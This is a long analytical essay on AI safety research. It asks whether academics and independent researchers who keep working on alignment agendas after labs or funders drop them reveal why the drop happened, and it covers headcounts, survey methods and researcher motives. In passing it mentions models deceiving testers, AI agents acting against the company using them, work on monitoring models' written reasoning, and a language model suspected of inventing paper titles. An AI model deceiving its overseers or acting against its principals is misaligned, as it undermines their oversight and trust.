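# Researchers Who Continue AI Alignment Agendas After Labs and Funders Drop Them

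## The question, and why outside researchers might answer it

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. It is part of AI safety, which also includes work such as finding ways to monitor a system that turns out to have the wrong aims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field came to be based largely outside universities, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Until quite recently, most academics considered the subject fringe. AI companies and nonprofits now do a growing share of the work because they have more money than universities and can move faster.

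Companies and their funders sometimes stop a line of alignment research that people elsewhere continue. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into parts that a person can read, and said it would give them lower priority. Other groups kept working with them. People who continue know the subject and have read much the same papers as the team that stopped, so their choice might help outside observers tell whether the research was failing or the company wanted its people for something else.

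### Agendas and the people who choose them

An agenda is a line of research with a shared problem, a shared method and a stated reason why it would help make AI safe. In unlearning, for example, the problem is that a model may pick up dangerous knowledge in training, such as knowledge of virology or hacking. The method is to erase that knowledge afterwards, or to change the training so that the model never acquires it. The stated reason is that a model without the knowledge is safer, and that erasing it costs far less than training a new model from scratch. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on unlearning full time. Its funders include two foundations, the British and Canadian government institutes for AI safety, and industry labs. If one of those labs stopped tomorrow, the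 agenda would shrink but continue.

Most agendas are less clearly defined than that. The survey's *Methodology* can group work into an agenda because it shares similar methods, similar aims or merely "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". By that definition, the field had about 70 agendas in 2025. Some are very coherent, such as the work on circuits at the AI company Anthropic, which aims to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Others are barely recognised as agendas. "Iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting a model's outputs towards what people want, has no leader and is funded by most of the industry.

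A drop is a lab's or sponsor's decision to stop or sharply cut its own work on an agenda, whether or not it announces the decision. The idea is most useful for agendas with a recognisable team and method. Anthropic could plainly drop circuits research, for example, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a company that sells a chatbot to drop iterative alignment.

No central body assigns research agendas. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, choose agendas for their own staff, and only a small share of that staff works on safety. Arb Research estimated that, across five large labs, safety teams made up under 5% of employees in the highest case and under 1% in the lowest. Labs also face strong commercial pressure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, found that within a year sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at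 Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. But managers don't fully control what researchers do, and a team can drop an agenda itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has remarked that he rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they want to.

Outside the labs, a few funders have a lot of influence over which agendas continue. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a foundation until recently called Open Philanthropy, which probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. Transformer, which itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reported that the foundation had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Funding decisions can establish an agenda as well as end one. Manifund (2026), an organisation that lets chosen individuals hand out grants, gave the interpretability group Timaeus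 its first $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far. Nonprofits can rely a little less on any one funder by raising money from several. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a research group that did this for its 2025 commitments, though Coefficient Giving was still among its main funders.

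University researchers have more freedom to choose what they work on, but much less money. The average computer science doctoral student lives on roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer, and training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Independent researchers do their research without an employer and live on grants, donations, savings or another job.

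An outsider to a particular drop is an academic, nonprofit researcher or independent researcher who does not work for the lab or funder that dropped the agenda. An outsider may still depend on that funder for money. A nonprofit researcher on a Coefficient Giving grant is an outsider whether OpenAI or Coefficient Giving drops the agenda, but may soon run out of money if Coefficient Giving does.

### How many people this concerns

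In January 2023, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide (90% confidence interval 200 to 1,000) worked directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, about three quarters of them in technical research. By September 2025, an organisation-by-organisation count found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work at roughly 70 organisations, and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure had grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

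That 600 includes only people at organisations known for AI safety. The figure comes from a web search for such organisations, a look at each one's team page and publications, and an intuitive guess. This method misses academics who study the same problems without using the label, researchers who spend half their week on the subject, and many Chinese groups. It can also undercount the groups it includes. The count gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 FTEs, but someone who works there would say 18. Many of the missing people are outsiders, which is a problem when comparing labs with outsiders.

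Estimates of alignment staff at the labs are no more certain. The same count gives OpenAI 15 technical FTEs and Anthropic 40, whereas Arb Research guessed that iterative alignment alone took up more than 500 across the industry. Both can be right, depending on whether training a chatbot to follow instructions politely counts as alignment research.

As of spring 2026, nobody had published a reliable full count for the year. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article for 80,000 Hours, put the number of people working on the most important challenges from AI at a few thousand, but those challenges also include misuse and concentrations of power. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number working on misalignment is in the thousands and well short of tens of thousands. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026)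 estimated that everyone working on safety at the companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. If the organisations in the 2025 count kept growing at about 20% a year, the rate *Methodology* gives for the field, they would have had more than 700 technical FTEs by autumn 2026. This extrapolation may be low, since training fellowships expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 alone.

Whichever figure one uses, few people work on each agenda. Six hundred people spread evenly over 70 agendas would be fewer than nine per agenda. The real spread is very uneven, and for some agendas "the outsiders who stayed" will mean a handful of people.

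### Two reasons to stop, and why they look alike

A drop is evidence-driven when results or arguments made the agenda look less promising, and opportunity-driven when something else became more useful, urgent, profitable or fashionable. Opportunity-driven drops can be justified. For example, a lab may be right to pull five people off a slow theoretical project because a new model has started deceiving its testers.

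Outsiders should respond differently to the two kinds of drop, though. An evidence-driven drop reveals something about the agenda itself, which a doctoral student about to spend four years on it, or a funder about to renew a grant, should take into account. An opportunity-driven drop mostly reflects the lab's priorities. If anything, it makes the agenda a better choice for an outsider, since fewer people are now working on it and the reasons for thinking it promising haven't changed.

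Both cases look the same from outside. The lab publishes fewer papers on the agenda, some staff move to other teams or leave, and perhaps a blog post explains why. The post sometimes goes a long way toward settling the matter, but what a lab publishes usually passes through people with other concerns. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and posts for unflattering implications, and whose comments mostly concerned appearances. This is one anonymous witness talking about one company, so it hardly shows that labs misstate their reasons for dropping work, but it does show why outsiders can't assume that a stated reason is the real one. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a lab that found bad results and didn't publish them looks just like a lab that lost interest.

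The two motives also mix. A team may put up with mediocre results for years while it has nothing better to do, then cite those results as its reason for leaving when something better turns up. Both the results and the alternative contributed to the decision, so the sensible question is how much each one mattered, and whether the team would have left because of the results alone.

### The control-group argument

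Outside researchers might serve as a control group, which consists of people like those affected by some cause but not exposed to it. Their behaviour shows what would have happened without that cause. Suppose an office gives its staff free bus passes, and within a month half of them have stopped driving to work. The passes may be the reason, but roadworks also began on the main road that month. The office next door can help separate the two explanations, because its staff use the same road but got no passes. If they have stopped driving too, the roadworks are the likelier explanation, and if they are still driving, it was probably the passes.

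For a dropped agenda, the roadworks correspond to public evidence and the passes correspond to the lab's private incentives.

1. A lab drops an agenda. Either the evidence about the agenda moved it, or something in its own situation did: a product deadline, a more exciting project, a change of management.
2. Outsiders who work on the agenda see the same public evidence as the lab.
3. They do not face the lab's incentives. They have no share in its sales targets and don't compete inside it for staff or computing power.
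4. So if the outsiders leave as well, the evidence probably moved both them and the lab, and the drop was probably evidence-driven.
5. If the outsiders stay, the evidence was probably not enough to make an informed person leave, and the lab's incentives probably explain the drop.

Both conclusions say "probably", and how much weight the word can bear depends on who the outsiders are.

So far we have used the comparison to diagnose why the lab left. People also use it to estimate what the agenda would have produced had the lab stayed, which requires different data. The diagnosis relies on whether the outsiders stayed, while the estimate uses their findings as a stand-in for the work the lab never did.

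Why a lab dropped an agenda (diagnosis) and whether the agenda would have worked (estimation) are separate questions. Suppose six academics keep going for three years after a lab drops an agenda, and discover very little. Their persistence suggests that the lab left for its own reasons, while their meagre results suggest that it lost little by leaving. Both can be true, because a lab can abandon an agenda for convenience when it was going nowhere anyway. A lab can also read the evidence fairly, leave because of it, and turn out to be wrong when somebody at a university finds the missing idea. So even if a lab dropped an agenda only to ship products, it doesn't follow that the agenda would have worked.

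The argument needs five conditions, none of which is guaranteed. First, the outsiders must share the lab's evidence. If the lab dropped the agenda because of an unpublished experiment on an unreleased model, outsiders may continue only because they don't know the result. Second, they must not be exposed to the lab's incentives, even indirectly, such as through a hope of being hired there or a funder who follows the lab's tastes. An outsider with such ties may leave when the lab does, even though the evidence has not changed.

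A third condition is willingness to change one's mind. If a researcher would continue an agenda whatever the results were, we can't learn anything about the results from their decision to continue.

The fourth condition is no spillover, meaning that the lab's decision does not influence the outsiders whom the comparison treats as unaffected. When a famous lab drops an agenda, students may pick other topics and reviewers may become less receptive to the old one. Outsiders who then leave are reacting to the lab's decision, but someone counting how many left would wrongly conclude that they had reacted to the evidence.

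Last, outsiders need the means to continue: a salary, computing power and models to study. A researcher whose grant runs out may leave while still convinced the agenda is sound. This condition matters even more for estimation, because an outsider with a few chips and one student may fail to find what a lab team with thousands of chips would have.

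## Establishing that an agenda was dropped and counting who stayed

The control-group argument assumes that a lab stopped work on an agenda and that some outsiders continued. Neither is easy to establish. Labs often stop without announcing it, and if an agenda has ten outsiders, misclassifying one changes the result by ten percentage points.

An observer should first date the drop, record how complete it was, and list the outsiders who were active before it, and only then find out what became of them. Someone who starts by looking for people still working on the agenda will easily find those who stayed but miss most of those who left.

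### Dating and grading the drop

The best evidence that an agenda was dropped is a published decision with results, such as Google DeepMind's March 2025 post on sparse autoencoders. The next best is a published decision without results, such as a foundation's announcement that it will no longer fund a topic. This tells outsiders the date but little about the cause. A team's breakup is weaker evidence, because its members may continue the same work elsewhere in the company. The weakest evidence is that papers stop appearing and nobody explains why.

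These grades measure how confident an observer can be that a drop happened, and when, but not whether it was evidence-driven.

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows why a team's dissolution deserves a low grade as evidence that a lab dropped an agenda. The team's goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. After it closed, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an earlier edition of the annual survey of the field, put only the team's name in its "Graveyard", a list of work known to be inactive. A reader objected that the whole team had gone, including its leaders, and that no new OpenAI work towards the goal had come to light. A survey contributor replied that OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing something relevant, and that the agenda was alive elsewhere in the field. The reader accepted the second point. A year later, Arb Research found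 no named successor to the team. An observer needs to date the end of the lab's own work on the agenda, which the team's closing date only approximates.

An agenda that fades without an announcement is hard to tell from one having a slow year. The 2024 edition listed no public output that year for two lab agendas, Tensor Programs at xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and externalised reasoning oversight at Anthropic. The latter meant getting a model to think out loud in English and checking its reasoning for signs of trouble. But a year without output may mean little. The theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had no public output in 2023 and then released several pieces of work in 2024, including one on estimating the probability of rare outputs. It would be more sensible to require at least two years without output before saying an agenda has faded.

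Whatever the grade, a range of dates for when the agenda was dropped is better than a single date. A lab may announce its decision after the work has stopped, and outside collaborators may hear of it months before the announcement. The list of people who were active beforehand should therefore come from before the earliest plausible date. If the agenda faded without an announcement, that means somewhat before the last paper, because the research was finished by the time the paper appeared.

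### Partial drops and other labs

Google DeepMind decided to lower the priority of sparse autoencoders, not to end all work on them. Arb Research listed the decision among the lab's publications for the year, not in the Graveyard. The 2025 Graveyard's only two entries were about half of FAIR (a research lab at Meta) and an agenda on the science of evaluations. Anyone who used the Graveyard as a list of dropped agendas would have missed one of the best-documented cases.

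It helps to measure the cut, for example by counting how many of the lab's staff published on the agenda in the year before and the year after, and to decide in advance how large a decline counts as dropping it. A team that goes from ten authors to two has dropped the agenda for most purposes, but a decline from ten to seven may only mean that some people were between projects.

The observer should also record whether other labs kept working on the agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reported that sparse autoencoders had funding from roughly everyone, including frontier labs. An outsider who kept using them after Google DeepMind's decision could therefore still hope for a job at another company. Staying is stronger evidence about the research when the lab that left was the only one working on it.

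### Listing the outsiders

The observer should finish the list of outsiders before checking who stayed. The list needs a cut-off date, each person's employer on that date, and a rule for inclusion, such as at least one paper, substantial forum post or grant on the agenda in the two years before the drop. Someone who worked for the lab until the drop and then continued at a university is neither an outsider who stayed nor a newcomer. The observer should count such people separately, or the agenda will appear to have gained outsiders when the same researchers have only changed employer.

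The annual surveys known as the Shallow Reviews are the most convenient place to start. They cover 2023, 2024 and 2025, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A typical entry gives an agenda's aim, why it might help, some names, funders, recent outputs and an estimate of FTEs. Two people produced the first edition. *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* (2024), the funding proposal for the second, explains that they summarised every live project and checked their summaries with a couple of dozen researchers. They wanted the next edition to cover shutdowns as well as progress.

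"Shallow" is a fair description, since contributors spent about an hour on each entry in the 2024 edition and about two hours in 2025, and they were not specialists in most of what they covered. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research asked ten friends in AI safety to read the draft, then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly review the parts they knew best.

The FTE figures are guesses from public information, with no stated formula, and most are wide bands such as 1–10 or 10–50. An agenda could fall from 48 people to 12 and stay in the same band. Between 2024 and 2025, the figure for red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their flaws, went from 10–50 to more than 100, while the figure for iterative alignment went from more than 1,000 to more than 500. AI companies probably did not halve the staff who adjust their models that year, and the second change need not mean a fall,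 since "more than 1,000" and "more than 500" can both be true of the same number of people.

Counts of outputs have a similar problem. The surveys linked to about 200 items in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field grows 20% a year, which would have turned 300 links into 360, so most of the rise to 800 probably came from a more thorough search. In 2024 the contributors reviewed the 100 most notable posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and added papers that seemed relevant. In 2025 they gathered every Alignment Forum post, all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract.

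Adding up the entries is also unreliable. The 2025 list for red-teaming has two entries for the same paper, which is about AI agents that act against the company using them. A commenter reported that three titles listed for the company AE Studio did not exist, although the links led to real papers, and suspected that a language model had made up the titles.

The survey categories also change between editions. FOCAL, a group that studies game theory for AI systems, had its own entry in 2024. In 2025, two of its researchers, Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, appeared under "Tools for aligning multiple AIs", a broader heading with a higher FTE estimate. Arb Research warns that its taxonomy is specific to the year. The surveys are therefore a good source for a first list of names, but they measure change poorly.

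Papers, forum posts and grants can extend that list. Papers give names and dates, but a co-author may have spent only a week on the project, so it is safer to count only people who had a leading role or wrote a second paper. Forum posts appear sooner and often describe plans or failed experiments that would never appear in a paper, though many academics don't write them. Grant records show what someone intended to work on and for how long. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* recorded $60,000 of announced funding for Dovetail Research, a group of about two people trying to formalise concepts such as agency. The group's output at that point was mostly exposition. The 2025 edition doesn't collate funding, so finding later grants means checking the funders' own records. A grant made after the drop is much better evidence that someone stayed than one made before it, because the earlier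 grant may not have run out yet.

### Following the people and the topic

Suppose a lab drops an agenda that 40 outsiders are working on. Two years later, 30 outsiders are working on it, including 12 of the original 40 and 18 newcomers.

Topic-level persistence is the number of outsiders on the agenda afterwards divided by the number before, here 30/40, or 75%. Person-level persistence is the share of the original outsiders who are still there, here 12/40, or 30%. The 75% figure is correct for the topic, but it would badly mislead readers who took it to mean that three quarters of the original outsiders stayed, because 28 of the 40 left.

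The person-level figure is more useful for diagnosing why the lab left, because newcomers never had to decide whether to leave. Topic-level persistence better indicates how much work the agenda still attracts.

Neither figure means much without a trend to compare it with. Suppose that similar agendas that no lab dropped grew from 40 outsiders to 60 over the same two years, with 20 of the original 40 still working on them.

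| | Dropped agenda | Similar agendas | Dropped relative to similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders before | 40 | 40 | |
| Outsiders after | 30 | 60 | |
| Topic-level persistence | 75% | 150% | 0.5 |
| Original outsiders still there | 12 | 20 | |
| Person-level persistence | 30% | 50% | 0.6 |

Relative to the trend, the dropped agenda has halved. Its loss of people looks less dramatic, because similar agendas also lost half of theirs.

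Some such loss is normal in science. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied 3,420 physicists, each with at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They linked papers by the same physicist that shared at least one reference, and treated each dense cluster of linked papers as a topic. Over the last century the number of topics in a career barely changed, but physicists came to switch between topics more often. Much of this switching was going back and forth, since recent physicists tended to work on several topics at once. A researcher whose latest paper is about something else may therefore not have left the agenda. A safer test is whether they did any work on it within a fixed period, such as the second year after the drop.

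The choice of comparison can also distort the result. Suppose ten of the 28 people who left the dropped agenda moved to the only similar one. Without them, the similar agenda would have grown to 50 people, and the dropped agenda would be at 0.75/1.25, or 60% of the trend, instead of the 50% from the first calculation. An observer who knows where the leavers went can make this correction.

If no agenda is similar enough, the growth of the whole field is a rough substitute. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) found about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, so an agenda that kept the same number of people would have lost half its share of the field. But part of the growth in any such count may come from finding groups that already existed. After a reader listed some organisations missing from that analysis, its author promised to add them.

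### How the counts go wrong

Researchers sometimes continue an agenda under another name, so a search for the old name misses them. In 2024 the Shallow Review still had an entry for shard theory, which treats a system's behaviour as the product of many separate influences. The outputs listed there included gradient routing, a method for confining what a model learns to a chosen part of its network. In 2025 shard theory had no entry, and Arb Research listed the gradient routing paper under unlearning. The Anthropic agenda that seemed to fade in 2024 may be a similar case, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published work in 2025 on monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

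These researchers count as stayers if they kept the problem and the method and changed only the label, but they have probably moved on if they also changed the method. References can help identify a change of label, because researchers who adopt new vocabulary may well keep citing the same papers. Zeng and colleagues could therefore cluster papers without keywords, although even their less strict sample required 20 papers per person, which would exclude many alignment researchers. Software that compares the texts of papers provides another check.

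Papers also keep appearing after their authors have stopped working on an agenda. The Shallow Reviews add to this problem because they overlap. The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024, and the previous edition came out late enough to include some of that December's papers. Both list OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, a way of training models to reason about safety rules before they answer, so not every entry in the 2025 edition is new work. To count as having stayed, a researcher must have started something since the drop. The first public version of a paper gives a better date than the conference version, and if an outsider experimented on a model that came out after the drop, at least that part of the work is new.

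Counting organisations can misclassify newcomers as people who stayed, because a university group may keep its name while every student in it changes. It can also miss people who stayed. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put the Krueger Lab at Cambridge in the Graveyard and listed the Krueger Lab at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as active. A count by institution would record one group lost and another gained, even though David Krueger was still doing the research. Avoiding both errors requires following named individuals, and checking that each name belongs to one person and that no forum pseudonym belongs to someone already on the list.

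People who publish nothing may still be working. In 2025 Arb Research knew of no public technical output from Conjecture, a company with an agenda on building AI out of understandable parts, but described it as otherwise active. Surveys also miss people who do publish. The first version of Arb's 2024 survey left out Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts and was the only person it later listed on that agenda. The contributors added him after he pointed this out in a comment. Until then, a reader comparing the survey with its previous edition would have concluded that the agenda had lost everyone. It is better to record people's status as unknown until someone has asked them.

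Academics who never used the field's vocabulary cause a subtler error. Some of them write about "steerability" where others write about alignment, and according to the 2024 edition, academic work was especially hard to find. If the search improves after the drop, an academic who had worked on the agenda all along will look like a newcomer. Adding that person to the original list corrects the mistake, but doing this only for people who are still active biases the share of stayers upward. In the invented example, suppose that five of the 18 newcomers turn out to have worked on the agenda before the drop. Adding them gives 17 stayers out of 45, or 38%. But the same improved search, applied to the earlier period, might also find ten academics who had worked on the agenda and left. The figure would then be 17 out of 55, or 31%, close to the original 30%.

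The other errors can change the result much more. Of the original 40 outsiders, 12 appear to have stayed. If four of those 12 have only published papers they began before the drop, the number of stayers falls to eight, or 20%. If instead all 12 did stay, and five of the 28 apparent leavers have renamed their work and another three are still doing it but haven't published, the number rises to 20, or 50%, the same as for the similar agendas. Whether an unusual number of people left after the drop therefore depends on the status of 12 people, the four in the first case and the eight in the second, and that is few enough to write to each of them and ask.

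## Why outsiders stay: belief, interest in the work and academic careers

Anyone who asks outsiders whether they still work on an agenda can also ask why. In the control-group argument, staying counts as a judgment on the evidence, but researchers have many reasons to continue that have little to do with an agenda's prospects. Most measurements of those reasons come from studies of biologists, programmers and amateur astronomers. For alignment, there are a few first-hand accounts.

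### Belief that the agenda is right

The argument works best for someone who stays because of a considered belief in the agenda. Steve Byrnes, whom Arb Research at first left out of its 2024 survey, has such a belief in his agenda on AI that works like the human brain. No lab dropped this agenda, so he isn't strictly a stayer, but he has explained his choice in detail. In *My AGI safety research 2025 review 26 plans* (2025), he argues that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is more powerful than language models, and that somebody will eventually copy or reinvent it. They will need a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training, and nobody yet knows of one that would keep such a system safe. Byrnes also guesses that language models will plateau before they reach general intelligence, though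 he admits they hadn't by the end of 2025.

For outsiders who stay because they believe in an agenda, the decision depends on its merits, but which evidence matters depends on what they believe. Continued progress in language models counts against Byrnes's guess about a plateau. It does less to weaken his other argument, that nobody knows what form general intelligence will take and very few people are preparing for the form he studies. An outsider who argues from neglect in this way may decide after a lab's bad results that an agenda is half as likely to work as before, and still stay because the lab's exit has left almost nobody else working on it.

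Two people on the same agenda can also rely on different claims. Another full-time researcher on loosely brain-like AI, who sets out a plan in *My research agenda and work*, expects such AI to be built from language models with humanlike additions. Rapid progress in language models would weaken Byrnes's case and might strengthen this one. It is therefore worth asking researchers who stay which claim they believe, as well as whether they believe in the agenda.

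A simple yes to the second question would mean little anyway. *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024) found that 53% of participants rated ideology highly as a reason for contributing to open-source software. Even among paid developers, the figure was 49%. But ideology's correlation with overall motivation was only 0.14, lower than for any other factor except hostility. Participants also had different ideologies in mind, from free software to social good. People readily endorse beliefs that explain little of their effort, and alignment researchers may do the same.

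### Enjoyment of the problem

A hobbyist here is someone who continues because they enjoy the problem, whether or not anyone pays for the work. Whether they stay hardly depends on the agenda's merit, and bad results drive them away only if those results make the work dull. For example, a puzzle about how a rational agent should reason about copies of itself is just as absorbing after a lab has concluded that solving it won't make AI safer.

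Enjoyment seems to become more important as people continue. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 242 open-source contributors, most of them unpaid, about why they had started and why they continued. Fun was mentioned by 9.2% as a reason to start and by 18.9% as a reason to continue. Mentions of liking the people they worked with rose from 3.2% to 8.8%, while mentions of ideology fell from 12.9% to 8.8%. These figures depend on people's memories of why they began, and the survey left out people who had quit. Fun may have risen partly because people who never came to enjoy the work had already left.

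The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Those percentages come from answers in people's own words, but when the researchers offered a list of reasons, about 91% agreed that they contributed for fun. An open question is therefore a better way to start when writing to stayers, because people tend to agree with everything on a list.

Enjoyment and a serious purpose often go together. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013) surveyed volunteers who classify the shapes of galaxies online. They analysed 10,992 responses, and the response rate was about 6%. The volunteers rated twelve motives separately and then chose the most important one. Contributing to research and the beauty of the images received similar ratings, but nearly 40% chose contributing to research as their main motive. Ratings for contributing and for fun had a correlation of only 0.28, so a volunteer's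 enjoyment was a weak predictor of whether they also wanted to advance astronomy. Similarly, researchers who enjoy working on a dropped alignment agenda may still be staying because they believe in it.

Volunteers surveyed through the project's forum rated fun and community higher than those surveyed through its newsletter. The newsletter group also received a small reward for answering, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, a list of outsiders drawn from forum posts may well include more hobbyists than one drawn from papers.

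Commitment to a mission can keep people too. *Do Good, Stay Longer?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which those meant to benefit society kept their contributors longer than conventional projects did. But nearly every alignment agenda has the same mission. Wanting to make AI safe explains why someone stays in the field, but it is as good a reason to switch to a better agenda as to stay on the old one.

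### Skills, reputation and academic careers

Learning an agenda can take months. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes starting full-time work with the researcher John Wentworth on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. A few hours of Wentworth's explanations gave her about a week of material, and she spent more of the first part of the year studying than working on new ideas. Someone who has spent months learning an agenda has a reason to continue regardless of new evidence, since much of the knowledge is useful only on that agenda.

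Scientists with past successes are also less likely to switch topics, as Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023) noted in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, which analysed some 31.8 million papers in physics, chemistry and biomedicine. Staying with an agenda after succeeding on it is ambiguous evidence about its merit, since the researcher may have succeeded because the agenda was a good one.

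Yang and colleagues also measured how far scientists moved when they switched. Those who often entered new areas, but only ones close to their previous work, later received up to 19% more citations per paper than others. For many researchers, a short move need not hurt their careers. Past investment is therefore a poor explanation for why an interpretability researcher would stay with a dropped method when a neighbouring one would use most of the same skills. It better explains why a theorist would stay if their mathematics has no use on any other agenda.

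Investment in a project can also stop people from looking at the evidence. In *Retrospective 12 sic months since MIRI*, a former MIRI contractor recalls a later project with four junior researchers. The contractor avoided questions that might have meant abandoning much of the work, and so continued for far too long on assumptions that no longer held. The programme that had recruited the juniors added to the pressure by requiring a three-month plan and a final product, since changing direction could have meant throwing away somebody's contribution.

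A doctoral thesis commits people to a topic for longer. A student halfway through one may read a lab's negative results, agree with them, and finish the thesis anyway, because a new topic would take another two years. A multi-year grant can also keep a professor on the work they promised to do. Their choice of work after the thesis or grant ends is much better evidence of why they continued.

Even then, a student who leaves may be leaving academia altogether, and an agenda staffed by doctoral students will lose many of them in any case. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* describes a survey of 854 doctoral students in science and engineering at 39 American universities. The economists Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann questioned them early in their studies and again three years later. About 80% began with an interest in an academic career, and a third of those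 had lost it by the time they neared graduation.

Tenure protects professors who continue an unfashionable agenda, even one that deserves to end, so whether they respond to evidence depends mostly on their temperament. Reviewers exert more pressure. According to earlier research that Yang and colleagues review, scientists who keep to established topics find it easier to win grants, attract collaborators and publish. Academics who doubt that an agenda will make AI safer may therefore still stay on it because reviewers know its methods.

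Students and funders can also influence what academics work on. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, the language researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that academics had taken it up partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. A professor who came for those reasons will probably stay only as long as students keep applying.

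### Who remains after others leave

Outsiders differ in how much contrary evidence it takes to change their minds. The most open-minded leave after the first bad result, and some of those who are harder to convince leave after each further one. After several years, the people still working on the agenda may be mostly those whom almost nothing would persuade. If they all agree that it is still promising, that is partly because those who disagreed have left.

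People also leave for reasons other than evidence about an agenda's merits. The former MIRI contractor spent months trying to decide whether MIRI was right that other people's research had no chance of making AI safe. The contractor was still undecided when they moved to experimental work, where the mentors and openings were. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn (2020) gave up after four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, named funding as the main requirement, and urged readers not to follow.

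Hiring also changes the makeup of the group. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Those who preferred industry were more interested in development and application, and cared more about salary and access to resources and less about independence, publishing and recognition from other scientists. If alignment researchers sort themselves the same way, those who remain outside will lean towards basic research, and some may not mind much if an agenda's practical prospects worsen.

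Labs probably hire many of the ablest outsiders, but ability can also keep people out of industry. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates on how they weighed the freedom to publish against higher pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. AI companies can often afford to pay it. But according to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, and some very able people may have stayed outside for that reason. The researchers who stay outside are not a random sample, but an observer can't assume they are the weaker ones.

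Those who remain may also think alike. Many alignment researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and often share offices, friends and funders. Alex Altair, who runs the small theory group Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This is understandable in a group of two or three people, but it makes new members likely to share the views of the old ones. Stayers who read the same forum and talk to each other every week are not judging independently. A stayer with no ties to that community, such as an academic who has never held one of its grants, adds a more independent judgment than another member would.

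### What giving up income shows

Selection and pressure distort the judgment of lab employees as well. The former OpenAI employee who described the company's review of papers told Transformer that it affected which projects people would take on, since nobody wants to spend months on work they may not be allowed to publish. An outsider with modest needs and no ambition to join a lab does not have that worry and can ignore fashionable topics. Such a person may give a more honest opinion than an employee could about whether an agenda still looks promising, although the outsider's reputation still depends on the agenda.

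Some outsiders also turn down a lot of money to continue. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that wouldn't be worth the cost to someone who didn't mean it. Refusing a lab salary and spending three more years on a dropped agenda is better evidence that a researcher believes in it than a blog post saying so.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) tested whether scientists accept lower pay for scientific freedom. Stern compared the job offers each person had received, using 166 offers made to 66 biologists. He did this because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which makes comparisons between people misleading. Firms that let their researchers publish offered about 25% less than firms that didn't, or some $15,000 a year on an average offer of just over $60,000. The discount disappeared when he compared offers across different people.

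Offers that let a biologist continue an existing project were the most similar to staying with an agenda. They also paid less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Stern allowed for the type of employer. The 25% figure rests on the few offers that did not permit publishing, since more than nine in ten did.

The main difficulty with dropped agendas is telling why researchers accept lower pay to continue them. Stern attributes the lower pay scientists accept to a "taste" for science, which includes recognition from peers and the freedom to choose one's own problems. Someone who pursues the work as a hobby has that taste as much as someone who believes in the agenda. Some people also don't value what they give up. In Sauermann and Roach's 2014 study, more than a third of the candidates most likely to go into industrial research would have given up publishing for no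 extra pay.

Others accept low pay as an investment in their careers. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would require from firms with different publishing policies, and found that some valued publishing as a way to advance science and others as a way to improve their career opportunities. An independent researcher who lives cheaply for two years in the hope of a lab job belongs with the second group, and may drop the agenda as soon as the labs stop hiring for it.

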